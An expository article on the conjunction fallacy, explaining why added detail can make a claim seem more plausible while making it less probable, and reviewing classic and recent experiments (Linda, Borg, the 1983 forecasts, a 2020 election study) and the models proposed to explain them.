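# Specificity traps in how people and language models judge plausibility

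## Specificity, plausibility and probability

Adding detail to a claim can make it sound more believable while making it less likely to be true. Consider two forecasts made in 1982 for the following year. In the first, oil consumption in the United States drops by 30%. In the second, oil prices rise dramatically and oil consumption drops by 30%. The second can sound more believable, but it cannot be more likely, because it requires the same drop in consumption and a price rise as well.

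The forecast without the price rise is at least as likely, because consumption drops in every year in which both things happen. But when the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave the two forecasts to separate groups of people in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the group whose forecast included the price rise gave a higher average estimate, 0.36% compared with 0.22% (geometric means).

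A forecast that oil prices will rise and consumption will fall makes a better story than a forecast that consumption will fall, because the price rise explains the drop. It is also less likely to come true, because both events have to happen. Psychologists have studied this conflict between plausibility and probability since the 1970s. It now matters for language models too, because people ask them to judge claims and write scenarios. A specificity trap occurs when detail changes how likely a person or model judges a claim to be without justifying the change.

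### The conjunction rule

The specificity of a claim is how much it rules out. Claim X is more specific than claim Y if Y is true whenever X is true, but not the reverse. The forecast that oil consumption will drop and prices will rise dramatically is more specific than the forecast that consumption will drop, because it also rules out a drop without a dramatic price rise. Length is a poor guide to specificity. "Oil consumption will drop, whether or not prices rise" is longer than "oil consumption will drop" but rules out exactly the same cases. Many pairs of claims cannot be ranked by specificity. For example, a forecast about oil is neither more nor less specific than a forecast about floods, because neither implies the other.

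The philosophers Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap also measured how much a claim rules out, in a 1952 theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005). They defined the content of a sentence as the set of possible worlds in which it is false, and measured that content as 1 minus the sentence's probability. For example, three tosses of a fair coin have eight possible results. "The first toss is heads" rules out four of them and has a content of 0.5, while "all three are heads" rules out seven and has a content of 0.875. A claim's content therefore rises by exactly as much as its probability falls. A contradiction has the most content because it rules out every possible world. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this result, writing that a contradiction is "too informative to be true".

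A low probability is therefore not a fault in itself. Tversky and Kahneman point out that "inflation will be between 6% and 9%" may be a more valuable forecast than "inflation will be between 3% and 12%", although the wider range is more likely to be right. The mistake is to assume that the more valuable claim is also the more probable one.

The conjunction rule rules this out for claims joined by "and". The probability of "A and B" cannot exceed the probability of A or of B. The proof takes two lines:

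P(B) = P(A and B) + P(not-A and B), because B happens either with A or without it.

P(not-A and B) is never below zero, so P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Swapping A and B gives the same result for A. The two sides are equal only when B has no chance of happening without A. For example, "the die shows a six and an even number" is as probable as "the die shows a six", because a six already guarantees an even number.

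The proof doesn't require A and B to be independent, or the events to be repeatable. An optimist and a pessimist about oil can disagree by any amount, but both have to follow the rule. Tversky and Kahneman add that the rule also holds in several rival systems for measuring uncertainty, including belief functions and possibility theory.

### Claims with several steps

A scenario is a conjunction with more parts, and the chain rule gives its probability:

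P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier steps)

Suppose a scenario has five steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before. The probability that the first two both happen is 64%. It falls to 51% for the first three, 41% for the first four and 33% for all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328), so the full scenario is unlikely even though each step is likely once the earlier ones have happened.

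In *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter for CIA analysts, Heuer (1999) multiplies the probabilities of three events, each 70%, to get 34%, and adds a fourth to get 24%. This is correct if the events are independent, or if each 70% already assumes that the earlier events have happened. If each 70% is the probability of that event on its own, the joint probability of the three could be anywhere from 10%, if at most one event ever fails to happen, to 70%, if either all three happen or none do. The steps of a story often make each other more likely, and in that case multiplying their stand-alone probabilities underestimates the story's probability. However the steps are related, a scenario is never more probable than its least probable step.

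The chain rule gives the probability of the whole scenario, which may be lower than the probability of its ending. If the five steps lead to a company's bankruptcy, the bankruptcy is at least 33% likely and may be much more likely, since the company could also go bankrupt in other ways.

### Four things that "detail" can mean

The conjunction rule covers details that add a condition that must hold for the claim to be true. People also use "detail" to mean evidence, lists of possibilities or lively description, and the rule does not apply to these in the same way.

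A detail affects a claim's probability differently when it is part of the claim than when it is evidence for it, as an example from Heuer shows. During the Vietnam War, a fighter fires on an American reconnaissance plane at twilight. Of the fighters in the area, 85% are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. The American pilot identifies the attacker as Cambodian, and in tests the pilot got such identifications right 80% of the time. In 100 encounters like this one, the pilot would report a Cambodian fighter 29 times, 12 times correctly and 17 times wrongly. The pilot's report therefore raises the probability of the claim "the fighter was Cambodian" from 15% to 12 in 29, or 41%.

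Before anyone knows what the pilot will say, the claim "The fighter is Cambodian and the pilot will identify it as Cambodian" has a probability of 12%, lower than the 15% probability that the fighter is Cambodian. Learning that the pilot identified it as Cambodian would raise that 15%, but including the identification in the claim lowers the claim's probability because one more thing has to come true. Evidence can properly raise or lower a probability, whereas an added condition can only lower it or leave it unchanged. In the oil case, news that prices had shot up would have been a good reason to expect lower consumption, but in the forecast the price rise was something that still had to happen.

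Unpacking adds a different kind of detail. It replaces the description of an event with a list of some or all of the ways it could happen. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, the probability that the man in the next seat on a plane is unmarried equals the probability that he is a bachelor plus the probability that he is divorced or widowed. Listing these possibilities doesn't change the claim, so the list alone is no reason to change its probability. But it can remind someone of cases they overlooked. Someone who had thought only of bachelors had set the estimate too low, and should raise it when reminded of widowers. Support theory, a psychological model, describes how such lists shift people's estimates. An incomplete list narrows the claim unless its items are only examples. "He is a bachelor or a widower" excludes divorced men, but "he is unmarried, perhaps a bachelor or a widower" does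 not.

Vividness means concrete, emotional or easily pictured content, whether or not it makes a claim more specific. Livelier wording alone should not change how probable a claim seems. Heuer lists vivid details among the factors that help people recall an event but are unrelated to its true probability. He expects a smoker whose father died of lung cancer to see more danger in smoking than a smoker who knows nobody who had the disease, though one more case barely changes the statistics. But a father's lung cancer can also be evidence about his child's inherited risk, so the example doesn't isolate the effect of vividness.

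Ordinary sentences mix these kinds of detail. The phrase "a dramatic increase in oil prices" narrows the 1982 forecast, reminds the reader of one way consumption could fall, and adds colour with "dramatic". Only the reminder could justify a higher estimate, and a reader who took it into account would have to make the estimate for the bare forecast at least as high.

### Plausibility

Aristotle advised poets to prefer "plausible impossibilities" to "implausible possibilities", a line that opens Connell's (2004) doctoral thesis on plausibility. The advice makes sense only if plausibility and probability can differ. Plausibility is how well a claim fits what one knows or expects.

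Connell and Keane (2006) propose in *A Model of Plausibility* that a scenario is highly plausible when many separate pieces of knowledge support it, the explanation is simple, and it requires little conjecture. "The balloon landed on the pin and burst" does well on all three. "The balloon landed on the pin and melted" does badly because the reader has to suppose that the pin was extremely hot. In their earlier experiments, people rated pairs of sentences as most plausible when they could read one event as the cause of the other, and less plausible when one event merely followed the other in time.

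Connell and Keane then built a computer model of these judgments. It searches a store of common-sense facts for ways to connect two sentences. Its rating, from 0 to 10, depends on how many connections it finds, how long they are, and how many need something the sentences do not mention. "The man saw the girl. The man waved" scored 8.6. "The girl waved at the cat. The cat boiled" scored 0.6. The model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.78, although no step of the calculation uses how often such events occur. The model rates the links between events, and an event stated alone has none. If people judge in anything like this way, adding a cause can raise the plausibility of a claim while lowering its probability. In two experiments, Connell (2004) found that people find even a normally implausible scenario more plausible when they are led to think of its events as a causal chain or a sequence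 in time.

Researchers do not all use "plausibility" in this sense. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 22 articles and found definitions ranging from fit with prior knowledge to apparent truthfulness, and in one case likelihood itself. In their own model, they argue that people trying to explain something surprising build a story from a beginning state to an end state, ask whether each transition makes sense, and stop when the story satisfies them. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the steps before it, could pass this test at every step and still be only 33% likely overall, because the procedure does not include multiplying the probabilities.

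The evidence for the proposal is thin because it comes from one reviewer, the senior author, who read reports of 23 cases and imagined himself in the position of the people involved. In one striking case from 1988, the captain of the American warship USS Vincennes had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was a commercial airliner or a military plane preparing to attack. According to Klein and colleagues, he rejected the airliner story because it left him with more to explain away. His ship shot down the aircraft, which was an Iranian airliner.

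### Coherence, calibration and accuracy

A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. The 1982 averages of 0.22% and 0.36% are incoherent as a pair, although no single person gave both. Coherent probabilities can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who had given 90% to the bare oil forecast and 80% to the longer one would have been coherent but badly wrong. Tversky and Kahneman still had reason to test for coherence, because a breach of the conjunction rule is an error whatever the correct probability is. Often there is no correct probability to compare an answer with, since people who know different things can reasonably give different probabilities to the same event.

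Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) gives the example of generals, who should win about 70% of the battles to which they give a 70% chance of success. Measuring calibration requires many explicit forecasts. Friedman notes that there are few in national security, because important events are rare, officials seldom state their uncertainty explicitly, and the most important judgments are often secret. In experiments, where researchers can measure calibration, most people are overconfident. According to Heuer, when people give ranges that they think have a 75% chance of containing the true figure, the figure falls outside much more than 25% of the time.

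An incoherent forecaster will also have trouble with calibration. Suppose someone judges 100 pairs of claims like the oil pair, always giving 20% to the event and 30% to the event with its cause. The event with its cause cannot happen more often than the event itself, so at least one of the two percentages must differ from how often those claims come true.

The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a general gives himself a 70% chance of winning each of ten battles and wins seven, his score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 for each victory and 0.7² = 0.49 for each defeat, for an average of 0.21. He is perfectly calibrated, but so is a general who gives 100% to the seven victories and 0% to the three defeats, which earns a score of 0. Calibration alone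 therefore does not show whether a forecaster can distinguish the battles that will be won from those that will be lost.

The Brier score also puts a price on breaking the conjunction rule. Take a single pair, with 20% on the event and 30% on the event with its cause, and replace both figures with 25%. The score improves whatever happens:

| Outcome | Score with 20% and 30% | Score with 25% and 25% |
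|---|---|---|
| The event does not happen | 0.0650 | 0.0625 |
| The event happens without the cause | 0.3650 | 0.3125 |
| The event happens with the cause | 0.5650 | 0.5625 |

The forecaster can make this repair without knowing anything about oil, and it does not make them well informed. If events of this kind happen nine times in ten, 25% is coherent but far too low.

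## Experiments on the conjunction fallacy

The best-known test of the conjunction rule is about a fictional woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and social justice as a student and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People ranked eight statements about her from most to least probable. One was that Linda is a bank teller. Another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement.

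Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller. But 89% of 88 undergraduates with no background in statistics ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely. So did 90% of 53 graduate and medical students who had taken statistics, and 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science who had taken advanced courses. Judging "A and B" more probable than A or than B is called the conjunction fallacy.

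Tversky and Kahneman attribute these answers to representativeness, the degree to which a case resembles the type or process that people compare it with. They had 88 undergraduates rank the same statements by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group. Of these students, 85% ranked feminist above feminist bank teller, and feminist bank teller above bank teller. The average ranks for resemblance and probability correlated at 0.98. The resemblance ranking is reasonable because a feminist bank teller is more like Linda than a typical bank teller is, but it is a mistake to rank probability the same way. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the description and called Linda simply a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

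Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to correct themselves once they saw both statements. In an indirect test, one group judges the statement that Linda is a feminist bank teller and another group judges the statement that she is a bank teller. In a direct test, the same people judge both. Seeing both statements made no difference among the undergraduates. On a scale where 1 was the most probable, "feminist bank teller" had an average rank of 3.3 and "bank teller" 4.4 in both tests.

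Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the error easier to notice. They cut the list to the two statements, and 85% of 142 undergraduates still chose the feminist bank teller. They showed 58 students an argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and an argument that Linda resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. The argument from resemblance convinced 65%. They asked 60 students which statement they would bet on to win $10, and 56% bet on the feminist bank teller. Most people obeyed the conjunction rule in only one group, 64 social science graduate students who had all taken several statistics courses and who rated the two statements on a scale, and 36% of that group still broke it.

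### Doctors, tennis and dice

Expert knowledge did not prevent the fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 doctors of internal medicine short cases, such as a 55-year-old woman with a blood clot in the lungs after a gallbladder operation, and asked them to rank symptoms by how likely each patient was to have them. In the woman's condition, shortness of breath is typical and partial paralysis is very unusual. Across the five cases, an average of 91% of answers ranked the combination of a typical and an unusual symptom as more likely than the unusual symptom alone. When the researchers showed another 24 doctors their own errors, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

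Predictions about tennis produced a similar result. In October 1980, after Björn Borg had won his fifth Wimbledon title, 93 people ranked possible outcomes by likelihood, supposing he reached the 1981 final. Of these, 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. People expected Borg to win, so adding a win made the forecast sound more like him.

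Another experiment used dice instead of descriptions of people. Students imagined, or in some cases watched, 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and could win $25 if the sequence they had picked came up. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can only come up if the shorter sequence does too. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of those who only imagined playing. The longer sequence has a higher share of green, so it looks more like what a mostly green die would produce.

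### Forecasts that include a cause

In the Linda problem, the added detail fits the person but has no particular connection with working in a bank. Forecasters usually add a detail that explains the event. Tversky and Kahneman tested this kind of detail with a question about Mr. F., a man picked at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Other students got a version in which the man over 55 was Mr. G., who was unrelated to Mr. F. and whose age did nothing to explain the heart attack. Their error rate was 29%.

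Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. Students read about Mr. P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling who was under police investigation. Of those asked to consider whether he had killed an employee, 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. The figure rose to 50% among students whose version said he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a motive raises the estimate when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and is not the first thing that comes to mind.

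The same pattern appeared in forecasts. In April 1982, 245 undergraduates estimated the chances of various events in 1983. Half of them estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. The other half estimated the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people. Their average was 3.1%, although this version allows only one cause and one starting place.

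That July, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would suspend relations. The averages (geometric means, as for the flood) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The gap was smaller for the forecasts about oil consumption, perhaps because a large drop in consumption makes people think of a price rise without prompting.

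Of the 1983 experiments, these most closely resemble how people encounter scenarios in ordinary life. The invasion gives a reason for the break in relations, just as each step of a real scenario helps explain the next. Each group also saw only one version of the forecast, as readers normally do, with no shorter version to compare it with. The online essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that using separate groups also prevents a misunderstanding, because people who saw only the suspension had no reason to read it as "suspension but no invasion".

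However, because the groups were separate, no one gave both estimates, as with the oil forecasts. No individual therefore committed the fallacy, and the averages do not show which group was further from the truth. Those who saw only the suspension may have estimated too low because they overlooked an invasion as a possible cause, and those who saw the invasion may have estimated too high because they found the story convincing.

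### "Bank teller" read as "bank teller and not a feminist"

Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, just as a customer who sees "tea" and "tea with milk" on a menu will probably take "tea" to mean tea without milk. On that reading, choosing the feminist bank teller would not be an error, because a woman like Linda may well be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a non-feminist one.

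Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 students to rate how likely each statement was from 1 to 9, since a rating makes sense even when one statement includes the other. The feminist bank teller got the higher rating from 82% of them. They then reworded the shorter statement to cover bank tellers "whether or not" they were active feminists, and the error rate fell to 57% among 75 students. Some of the errors may therefore come from taking "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, but most students still made the error when the wording ruled out that reading.

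When separate groups rated the statements, "bank teller" averaged 3.3, the new wording, "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", averaged 3.9, and "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" averaged 4.5. The first two statements mean the same thing, so mentioning feminism was enough to raise the rating, even without saying that Linda was active in the movement.

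The instructions reminded the doctors that a patient could have several of the symptoms, and 60 of the 62 who answered a follow-up question said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the only one. To check the tennis question, another 56 students looked at the set-by-set results of imaginary matches, and they accepted matches that Borg went on to win as cases of "Borg will lose the first set".

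Another solution is to list the narrow reading as a separate option, so that "blond hair", for example, no longer needs to mean "blond hair but not blue eyes". Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) asked people whether a Scandinavian was most likely to have blond hair, blond hair and blue eyes, or blond hair without blue eyes. The fallacy persisted even with the third option. Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024) describe this question in *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* and conclude from their review that such changes can lower the rate of the fallacy but rarely bring it to zero.

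### "Probable" read as "plausible"

Another objection is that people understand the claims correctly but give "probable" its everyday meaning. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich and then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person who spoke limited German. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule. Only seven of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical. The most common explanation was "possibility", and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation. When the same students chose from a list of meanings, "plausibility" was among their most frequent choices.

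Hertwig and Gigerenzer explain this by the conversational convention that listeners assume what they are told is relevant. The conjunction rule ranks the two bank-teller statements without any information about Linda, so a reader who assumes that her description must matter will look for another meaning of "probable", such as "plausible". A weak point in this argument is that the description is relevant to how probable each statement is, even though it doesn't affect their ranking.

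Researchers can still test the explanation by giving the description another purpose. In Salzburg, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked some students how typical Linda was of each group before asking how probable each statement was. Of these students, 59% made the error, compared with 88% of those who answered only the probability question. Among students who thought aloud, the rates were 27% and 82%. The drops are large, but each group had only 22 to 24 people, and Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the drop larger. Earlier results from Macdonald and Gilhooly also support the explanation. People who ranked the statements by how "believable" they were gave almost the same average ranks as those who ranked them by how "probable" they were.

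The dice game matters because bets avoid the word "probability". Hertwig and Gigerenzer reply that betting did reduce errors in the Linda problem, from 89% to 56%. They add that students in the dice game may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens in any order. In that case the longer sequence is the better choice, because the chance of getting two greens and four reds in six rolls is 8.2%, while the chance of getting one green and four reds in five rolls is 4.1%.

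In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy*, Sides and colleagues (2002) therefore combined bets with statements that could only be read as conjunctions. People made the error as often when they bet as when they judged probability. The Istanbul forecasts are also hard to explain as judgments of plausibility, because the analysts had to choose from a scale of percentages.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer may well be right about many of the Linda rankings, in which case those students reasoned better than their answers suggest. But someone who asks how probable a scenario is and receives a judgment of how plausible it is can still end up preparing for the less likely of two events.

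### How many women out of 100?

Asking about numbers of people reduces the fallacy most. In another version of the health survey, Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of the men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher answer to the second question. When the questions asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25% of students made this error. Among 360 students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55, 11% did.

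Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that thinking about individual men makes it easy to see that one group lies inside the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that the important change is in the meaning of the question, since "how many" leaves little room for plausibility. They tested the two explanations by changing one feature of the Linda problem at a time:

| Version of the Linda problem | Share who broke the rule |
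|---|---|
| How many of 200 women who share Linda's features | 13% of 23 |
| Linda described alone, then how many of 200 women like her | 20% of 25 |
| Linda described alone, then how many women like her, with no total given | 16% of 25 |
| Linda picked at random from 200 such women, then the probability | 67% of 24 |

Asking about frequency instead of probability reduced errors even when the question left out the number of women, while mentioning a group of 200 women in a probability question helped little. This favours Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation. Part of the improvement occurs because people also break the conjunction rule less often when they estimate figures than when they rank statements. Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute to this about 30 of the roughly 70 percentage points separating the usual ranking question from the frequency question.

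In all these versions, however, the same people judged both categories. In 1996 Kahneman and Tversky asked some people how many women like Linda were bank tellers and asked others how many were "bank tellers and active feminists". The average estimate was again higher for the feminist bank tellers. Asking for frequencies had helped people who could compare the two categories, but people who saw only one still relied on resemblance.

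### "And" read loosely

Hertwig responded that "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean all the bank tellers plus all the feminists, a group at least as large as the bank tellers. Similarly, "We invited friends and colleagues" usually means that both friends and colleagues came, including friends who are not colleagues. Hertwig repeated the experiment in Munich with 30 students in each group, who estimated numbers out of 1,000 women. Their average estimates were 132 for "bank tellers", 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", so the effect disappeared once the wording was clear.

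Kahneman and Hertwig then agreed to settle the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) report the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*. They focused on the phrase "bank tellers and are feminists", which cannot easily mean bank tellers plus feminists. Kahneman predicted that people would give it a higher number than "bank tellers", and Hertwig predicted that they would not. Separate groups estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each phrase:

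| Phrase | Experiment 1: with one unrelated item | Experiment 2: no other items | Experiment 3: with five unrelated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| "bank tellers" | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| "bank tellers and feminists" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| "bank tellers and are feminists" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Kahneman's prediction held when people also judged other groups, such as high school teachers, and Hertwig's held when they did not. Neither researcher had expected the other groups to matter so much.

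Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about why the other items mattered. Kahneman thought that people compare the groups when there are other items, and so judge each group by its typical member. With a single item, they examine the wording and notice that "and are" narrows the group. Hertwig pointed out that this should change the estimate for "bank tellers and are feminists", which hardly moved between the second and third experiments, while the estimate for bank tellers fell from 21.4 to 14.3. A researcher could therefore create or remove the effect by choosing the other items.

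Hertwig conceded that the ambiguity of "and" is only one cause among several, and Kahneman conceded that people sometimes overcome their reliance on resemblance. The results also varied with the character. For James, a rebellious artist's son, the question was how many such men are Republicans and artists, and the first experiment found no effect with any wording.

Two kinds of evidence suggest that a loose reading of "and" cannot be the main cause of the fallacy. Tentori and colleagues asked people how they had understood the word. Most had taken it to mean that both things were true, and those people still committed the fallacy, whether the question was about probability or frequency. An experiment by Tversky and Kahneman used neither "and" nor "probable". They asked one group how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "-ing", and another group how many would have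 "n" as their sixth letter. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, although every seven-letter word ending in "-ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. The likely cause here is that words ending in "-ing" are easier to recall.

### Recent replications and an election study

In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the joint experiment with 1,032 people and a preregistered plan. Separate groups judged the likely item, the unlikely item, or a combination worded with "and" or "and are". The effect appeared for Linda, and the results did not support ambiguity as an explanation. There was again no effect for James, so FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the outcome as mixed. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of error in predictions about physical events, where there is no personality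 to match with a stereotype.

The largest recent dataset comes from Huang and colleagues, who recruited 1,451 Americans online shortly before the 2020 presidential election. They kept the answers of 1,162 after removing incomplete responses, suspected bots and people who had failed an attention check. Each person used a slider to estimate 78 probabilities about Joe Biden and Donald Trump winning particular states. Some people judged Ohio, Missouri and Michigan, and others judged Georgia, Montana and Nevada. Everyone first judged single results, such as Biden winning Ohio, and then pairs of results, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri.

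In 59.4% of the judgments about two results together, people gave the pair a higher probability than at least one of the results alone. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compared GPT-5 with the 553 of these people in the "low-complexity" groups, who finished the questions about one pair of states before starting the next. The figure for those groups was 58.5%.

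Double errors, in which the pair received a higher probability than both of its parts, made up 62% of these errors according to Huang and colleagues and 37% according to Imannezhad and colleagues. The other errors made up 38% and 63% respectively, so one paper may have swapped the labels. A real difference is unlikely, because Huang and colleagues found that the order of the questions made no noticeable difference to the answers.

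A rate near 59% is less striking than it sounds, because it includes answers that broke the rule by as little as one percentage point on the slider. Three sliders set at random would break the rule about 67% of the time, since the conjunction would have the lowest figure only a third of the time.

Other answers in the study show that the figures were unreliable. The probabilities of the four possible combinations of winners in two states should add up to 100%, but in the data analysed by Imannezhad and colleagues, people missed that total by an average of 125 percentage points. Leaving all four sliders at their starting position of 50% would have missed it by only 100. The election study therefore shows that people's probabilities often fail to fit together, but it provides little evidence about whether a good story makes an event seem more likely. Careful thinking seemed to help, as people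 who scored higher on a test of three short problems whose obvious answers are wrong made errors less often.

### How large the effect is

When the same people judge both claims, the size of the effect is the share of them who break the rule:

| How the question was asked | Share who broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Doctors ranking symptoms | 91% on average |
| Linda, ranked among eight statements | 85–90% |
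| Linda, choice between two statements | 85% |
| Linda, ratings from 1 to 9 | 82% |
| Borg, ranked among four outcomes | 72% |
| Linda, with "whether or not" | 57% |
| Linda, choice of a $10 bet | 56% |
| Linda, ratings by graduate students trained in statistics | 36% |
| Heart attacks, number of men out of 100 | 25% |
| Linda, number of women | 0–20% |

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, so these rates don't estimate how often people make it in daily life. The choice of events affects the rate as much as the wording does. Costello and Watts (2017) cite experiments in which the rate reached 85% when one event was unlikely and the other likely, but fell to 10% when both were unlikely.

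When different people judge each claim, the size of the effect is the gap between their average estimates. Adding an invasion of Poland to a claim made the average estimate 3.4 times as high, although the increase was only a third of a percentage point. The ratio was 1.6 for the oil forecasts and 1.4 for the flood. For "bank tellers and are feminists" compared with "bank tellers", the ratio was 1.6 when people also judged other groups and 1.0 when they judged nothing else.

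## Why an added detail can raise a probability judgment

People break the conjunction rule about 90% of the time in some problems and less than 10% of the time in others. Psychologists have proposed six main explanations. In some, the content of the added detail misleads people. In others, the detail only makes the question harder, and random errors lead people to break the rule. Averaging several answers might cancel random errors, but it would not make a misleading story less convincing.

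In the formulas below, A is the less likely claim, such as "Linda is a bank teller", and B is the added detail, such as "Linda is active in the feminist movement".

### Representativeness

Critics found Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, that people judge resemblance instead of probability, too vague to predict when the fallacy would occur. In 2001, Tenenbaum and Griffiths turned the idea into a formula, which Tentori describes in the chapter *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*. A piece of evidence e, such as the description of Linda, is representative of a hypothesis h to the degree

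log [P(e given h) ÷ P(e given not-h)]

Suppose the description fits 1% of bank tellers, 5% of feminist bank tellers and about 2% of other women. The ratio inside the brackets is 0.5 for "bank teller" and 2.5 for "feminist bank teller". The longer claim gets the higher score because the formula doesn't include how many women belong to each group.

The fallacy does not depend on resemblance, though resemblance may still contribute to the Linda rankings. If it did, the fallacy should be rarer when there is no typical member to compare with. Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen tested this in 1991, and *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) cites their experiments as evidence against representativeness. Some questions were about the eyes and hair colour of aliens on imaginary planets, and people committed the fallacy as often as they did in Linda-type problems whose parts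 were equally probable. Other questions joined claims about two different people, for example that Linda is a feminist and that a man called Bill plays jazz. The fallacy was just as common there, even though no single person can resemble that combination.

### Averaging the parts

People may instead judge each part separately and then take something like an average. In the configural weighted average model, the less likely part gets more weight:

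Judged P(A and B) = w × P(A) + (1 − w) × P(B), with w between 0.5 and 1

*Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) gives the example of two boxes of marbles, one 50% black and the other 80% black. The chance of drawing a black marble from both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%. If the lower probability is given a weight (w) of 0.8, the value used in the paper's tests, the weighted average is 56%, which is higher than the 50% chance of drawing a black marble from the first box alone.

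In their first experiment, 29 students in Basel watched marbles come out of coloured boxes and then estimated the chances of various draws. As the students gained experience, the correlation between their estimates for two boxes and the true probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.62. But the estimates remained too high, by an average of 18 percentage points at first and 17 later. Averaging would produce both results, because a weighted average rises and falls with the true probability but stays above it. The students also broke the conjunction rule in about half of their judgments, although the task involved no story or stereotype.

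The weighted-average model predicts too many errors. A weighted average of two different probabilities is higher than the lower one, so people should almost always break the conjunction rule by judging two events together more likely than the less likely event alone. Supporters therefore add random noise to the model, which sometimes lowers the estimate for the conjunction. Costello and Watts point out that noise raises estimates as often as it lowers them, so the error rate should still be at least 50%. In a 1996 experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon, the rate averaged 30% for pairs of unlikely events and was only 7% for one pair.

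### Confirmation by the evidence

Evidence e confirms a hypothesis h when it raises the hypothesis's probability, so that P(h given e) is greater than P(h). A claim can be very probable even if the evidence doesn't confirm it. For example, most people own an umbrella, and learning that someone has a degree in violin performance doesn't change the probability that they own one. The degree does make it more likely that they give music lessons, although this may still be less likely than owning an umbrella.

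Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori argued in 2008 that people who commit the conjunction fallacy are responding to confirmation, meaning how strongly the available information supports the added detail. Tentori, Crupi and Russo tested this in 2013 by separating confirmation from probability. They told people that O. has a degree in violin performance and asked whether it was most probable that O. is an expert mountaineer, is an expert mountaineer and gives music lessons, or is an expert mountaineer and owns an umbrella. Of those who committed the fallacy, 83% chose the music lessons and 17% the umbrella. In a second problem, 79% of the fallacious answers were "M. is Swiss and can ski", and 21% were "M. is Swiss and has a driving license".

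Averaging predicts that adding a more probable detail to a claim raises its judged probability. Suppose the probabilities are 5% for mountaineering, 60% for music lessons and 90% for an umbrella. With a weight w of 0.8 on mountaineering and 0.2 on the added detail, the weighted average is 16% for the claim with music lessons and 22% for the claim with the umbrella, both higher than the 5% for mountaineering alone.

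A later study suggests that people might rely on confirmation because they may have a better sense of how evidence bears on a claim than of how probable the claim is. Tentori and colleagues surveyed 200 students at University College London about matters such as driving licences and cigars, which gave them the true percentages of men and women with each trait. They then asked other students how probable each trait was for a male or female student, and how much knowing the student's sex supported it. According to *What can the conjunction fallacy tell us about human reasoning?*, the judgments of support were more accurate than the probability judgments and changed less when the students returned 7 to 10 days later. The judgments of support also predicted the direction of the errors in the probability judgments.

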